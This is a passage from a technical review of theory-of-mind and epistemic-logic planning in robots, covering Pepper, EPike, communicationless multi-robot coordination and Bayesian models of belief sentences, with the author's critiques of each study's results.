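For each plan, either the robot believes that the plan works and that the human thinks it works, or the robot believes that the plan fails and that the human thinks it fails. To evaluate the formula, the program works backwards through each plan to find the conditions that must hold at the start. For Alice's plan, these include the bowl being in cabinet 1. This turns a belief about a plan into a belief about facts, which RP-MEP can handle.

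Agreement alone doesn't guarantee help. Pepper could tell Alice that the bowl isn't in cabinet 1 and then move it somewhere else entirely. Both would agree that neither plan works, but Alice would still have no bowl. Shvo and colleagues therefore also require at least one plan that the robot believes is valid and believes the human considers valid. Pepper then has to tell Alice where the bowl is or put it back in cabinet 1. The method extends one from *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022), which dealt with a single plan and resolved people's misconceptions in a user study.

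In the robot study, participants watched videos of three scenes and rated how well Pepper recognised, predicted and adapted to people's thoughts, and how helpful it was. In every scene, Pepper scored significantly higher on all four scales with the full system than in a comparison condition called "ToM-Def" (presumably short for a deficient theory of mind). The reported ranks imply groups of 39 and 41 people. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the full system would give the higher rating in 73% to 86% of cases, counting ties as half.

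These ratings concern Pepper's choice of actions, not its ability to carry them out. The researchers put a phone charger in its hand, closed a door for it and recorded its lines themselves. In one scene they also gave the system the person's goal, which was to tell a friend a secret without a third person learning it.

In small simulated problems, recognising the goal took under 1.5 seconds and choosing Pepper's actions took under 2.5 seconds. In two larger standard domains, recognising the goal could take minutes, and choosing the actions could take up to five minutes.

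### A teammate who doesn't know the rules

Pepper's program derives beliefs about plans from beliefs about facts. In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, Zhang and Williams (2023) instead represent plans directly in the worlds. Each world is a knowledge base, a list of constraints that any successful plan must satisfy.

In their example, a robot fetches a container and a human fetches a drink. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but only the robot knows this rule. The model has one world with the rule and one without it, and the human finds the world without it more plausible. If $sat(c)$ means that $c$ is compatible with the knowledge base, the disagreement is

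$$B_R \neg sat(\text{mug} \land \text{juice}) \;\land\; B_R B_H\, sat(\text{mug} \land \text{juice})$$

The robot believes that juice in the mug won't do, and believes that the human thinks it will.

The logic is conditional doxastic logic, in which $B_a^{\psi}\varphi$ means "agent $a$ believes $\varphi$ given $\psi$". These conditional beliefs specify in advance how each agent would respond to new information. If the robot explains that it believes the rule, the update removes the world without the rule, and the human comes to believe the rule too. A modeller can also describe a human who wouldn't trust the explanation.

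The system also represents intentions as constraints. When the robot picks up the mug, every knowledge base gains the constraint "mug", and in the world with the rule, only coffee remains possible. The agents infer each other's plans from what is still feasible, without comparing costs. As with the plain event models of the hall, agents in such a system would learn nothing from R's move to the left.

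The planner, Epistemic Pike (EPike), uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate the next three physical actions, predicting the teammate's choices from the teammate's point of view. It can act, wait, explain a constraint, ask a question or announce an intention. Each message multiplies a plan's score by 0.9 or 0.85, so EPike avoids messages whose benefit doesn't outweigh this penalty. An action that would surprise the teammate scores zero, so EPike explains it first. This makes EPike easier to follow but prevents it from using a surprising action as a signal.

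Zhang and Williams compared EPike with their own version of Pike, an earlier system that assumes everyone knows the same set of plans. Two copies of the same program worked together on breakfast, word-puzzle and search-and-rescue tasks, and on random tasks where they disagreed about up to three constraints. They report the results only as plots. On the random tasks, EPike always failed less often than Pike and, given enough time, succeeded more often. When EPike didn't succeed, it had usually stopped because it found no good action before the time limit. It also became much slower as the copies disagreed about more constraints.

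No people took part, and both agents saw every action. Zhang (2024), in *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, considers teams whose members may not be able to observe each other.

### Robots that can't send messages

EPike can explain itself whenever a move might confuse its teammate. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) instead covers robots that must divide up tasks without exchanging messages. Each possible world assigns every robot to a task, and the robots consider only assignments that would complete the mission.

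A robot estimates where the others are going from distances or angles. For each order of reasoning $k$, it calculates how well the positions fit each goal, and then combines the results:

$$e^{(k)} = e^{-h^{(k)}/\eta}, \qquad P(G) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k e^{(k)}\Big)$$

Here $h^{(k)}$ measures how poorly the positions fit a goal, and $\eta$ sets the scale. To get the probability of a whole assignment, the robot multiplies the probabilities for the individual robots, discards the invalid assignments and rescales the rest.

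Suppose two robots must go to different goals, A and B. Based on each robot's movement alone, the probability that it is going to A is 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Sending the first to A and the second to B gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the opposite assignment gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.73 and 0.27. The second robot is therefore probably going to B, although its own movement pointed slightly to A.

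The robots choose their movements by active inference, a method from neuroscience in which an agent tries to minimise a quantity called free energy. Here, free energy combines uncertainty about the assignment with a measure of how badly the robot's beliefs fit its observations. In the laboratory, the robots took exaggerated paths towards their goals, much like the paths that legible-motion planners produce.

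Bramblett and colleagues describe this as up to third-order reasoning, but their orders don't match modal depth. A robot's first-order beliefs are about another robot, its second-order beliefs are about what another robot believes about it, and its third-order beliefs are about what other robots believe about each other. The second and third orders both have the form $B_i B_j \varphi$, so both have modal depth 2.

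They tested the method in simulation against a greedy method and a first-order version of active inference. In one set of tests, two to five robots had to meet at one of two to five goals, with 50 trials for each combination. In another, the robots had to go to separate goals. Robots using higher-order reasoning succeeded more often in both sets, and the baselines got worse as teams grew. When teams had 20 to 45 tasks to complete, the methods differed little for two robots but clearly for four or more.

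In *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations*, Reasoner and Bezzo (2026) study a harder case, in which all the robots have to reach a task whose location they don't know. The epistemic state records only whether each robot has found the task. Instead of a goal, each robot has a behaviour, such as exploring, waiting at the task or fetching a teammate.

Each robot simulates where its teammates are and where each teammate expects the rest of the team to be. When a robot finds the task, it works out which teammates would already have passed the task and what they would have done next. For example, the green robot infers that the blue robot found the task earlier and went to fetch the red robot, so the green robot waits.

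A robot that unexpectedly meets a teammate turns away from it to explore elsewhere. To fetch a teammate for a task, a robot therefore appears on the teammate's side opposite the task, so that the teammate turns towards the task. Robots also use nested beliefs to stay predictable. After going around an obstacle, a robot gradually returns to where it thinks the others expect it to be.

In 600 simulated trials with two to four robots, the method was at least as fast as a first-order baseline in 93.3% of cases and slower in the other 40. The 93.3% includes ties, where fetching would have saved no time. When a robot did fetch a teammate, the team finished 169 seconds (20.8%) sooner on average. The plot of these savings covers "improved trials", so the average may leave out cases where fetching slowed the team down. In one laboratory run, the team took 115 seconds instead of 199, a reduction of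 42%. The paper gives the reduction as 57.8%, which is the share of the time that remained.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from nested beliefs, because the baseline, as Reasoner and Bezzo describe it, only predicts where teammates are and explores elsewhere. Comparing the system with a baseline that could fetch teammates but had only first-order beliefs would show what nested beliefs add.

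### Testing sentences about beliefs against inverse planning

The link between logic and probability is most explicit in two models of how people interpret sentences such as "The player believes there is a red key in box 1." Both models evaluate belief formulas using beliefs inferred through inverse planning, though neither model plans.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 100 people watched a player collect keys to reach one of four gems. Some keys were in closed boxes whose contents the player knew but the viewers didn't. The model considers every combination of goal and box contents and updates each one's probability using the noisy-rationality likelihood. The probability of a belief sentence is the total probability of the combinations in which the sentence is true.

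The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A version that assumed the player moved closer to its gem, without planning to collect keys, reached at most 0.19 for either. People also seemed to judge each sentence by the evidence for it and ignore how likely it was to begin with. The correlation for beliefs fell to 0.86 when the model started by treating every arrangement of keys as equally likely, instead of giving each sentence even odds of being true.

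*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) then allowed the player to be unsure or wrong. A language model translates each sentence into a formula that compares the probability the player assigns to a fact with a threshold, much as in probabilistic epistemic logic. The fitted thresholds are 0.20 for "might", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "certain".

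The observer assigns a probability to each of the player's possible belief states, and each belief state itself consists of probabilities. Suppose the player's probability that a key is in box 1 could be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the observer assigns these cases probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The sentence "The player thinks the key might be in box 1" then has a probability of 0.9, because it is true in the last three cases. "The player believes the key is in box 1" has a probability of 0.4, because it is true only in the last case. To predict people's ratings, the model adjusts these figures as if each sentence had started with a probability of 0.5.

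Forty-two people wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and 198 others rated a selection of them. The model's correlation with the ratings was 0.76, or 0.81 with hand-checked translations. It fell to 0.40 in a simplified version without planning for keys, and to 0.10 in one where the player's beliefs were always true. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reached 0.52 when it also saw examples of human ratings. The thresholds and $\beta$ were fitted to the same ratings, which favours the full model. But its advantage over the simplified versions remained even with deliberately unfavourable parameters.

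The belief operator in these formulas applies only to facts about the world. The model can evaluate "the player believes the key is in box 1" but not "the player believes that Bob believes the key is in box 1". To plan for $B_O g_A$, R would also need a model of what O infers from R's moves.

### What gets lost between logic and probability

Each system gets its nested structure from one component and its graded evidence, if any, from another. Information disappears where they meet:

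| System | Source of nested structure | Source of graded evidence | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | belief formulas in RP-MEP | plan costs in the goal recogniser | all candidate goals but one |
| EPike | plausibility order over knowledge bases | none for inferring intentions | how strongly a move suggests a plan |
| robots dividing up tasks | simulated viewpoints | distances and angles | which viewpoint the evidence came from |
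| robots searching for a task | simulated viewpoints | fixed increases and decreases in probability | all epistemic states but the likeliest |
| the model of uncertain players | one belief operator | inverse planning | beliefs about beliefs |

Pepper and the searching robots use probabilities or costs to choose one hypothesis, then plan as if it were certain. If soup had a probability of 0.55 and coffee 0.45, Pepper would help with the soup just as it would if soup's probability were 0.99. It couldn't choose an action useful for both.

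EPike's search assigns probabilities to a teammate's next action, but it doesn't use them, as inverse planning would, to infer the teammate's intention from the action the teammate took.

When the robots divide up tasks, adding the evidence from all orders can hide a false belief. Suppose a robot's own observations give evidence of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, while the view it attributes to a teammate gives 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The totals are equal, so the softmax gives each goal a probability of 0.5. Two neutral viewpoints would give the same result, but a planner looking for a feint would need to tell these cases apart. Bramblett and colleagues prove that higher-order reasoning reduces uncertainty if errors in the other robots' observations average to zero, but a deliberate feint would push the errors in one direction.

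The model of uncertain players has a different limitation. It builds each starting belief from three equally weighted particles, each standing for one arrangement of the keys, so the player's initial probability for a fact can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The thresholds for "likely", "believes" and "certain" all lie between 2/3 and 1, so a fact meets any of them only if it holds in all three particles. For these starting beliefs, "believes" works like the ordinary operator $B$, with the particles as the worlds the player considers possible. The answer is graded only because the observer is uncertain about which belief the player has.

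More particles would distinguish the words, but the number of starting beliefs grows quickly. With four possible arrangements of keys, three particles give 20 and ten give 286.

### Comparing logical and probabilistic observers

None of these studies compares a logical observer with a probabilistic one on the same legibility or deception task. The closest comparison is in *Grounding Language about Belief*, but it concerns how people judge a player's beliefs. Ying and colleagues included an observer model that was given the contents of the boxes and deduced the player's beliefs from them. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.64, compared with 0.92 for the Bayesian model. Another observer model could deduce nothing and rated every sentence false, so its answers never varied and no correlation could be computed.

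This is a weak test of the logical approach because neither observer learned anything from the player's moves. With an expectation model or a plausibility order, an observer would have changed its answers as the player walked past a box.

For legibility, MacNally and colleagues came close by testing one planner with two observers, a yes-or-no goal recogniser and one that compared costs. But both observers were simulated, and neither had beliefs about anyone else's beliefs.

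The hall could be used for a more direct test with people. R could go left and then take a step that favours B only very slightly. That step would change the belief of an observer with a plausibility order, but it should hardly affect a Bayesian observer, even one who thinks R may change its goal.
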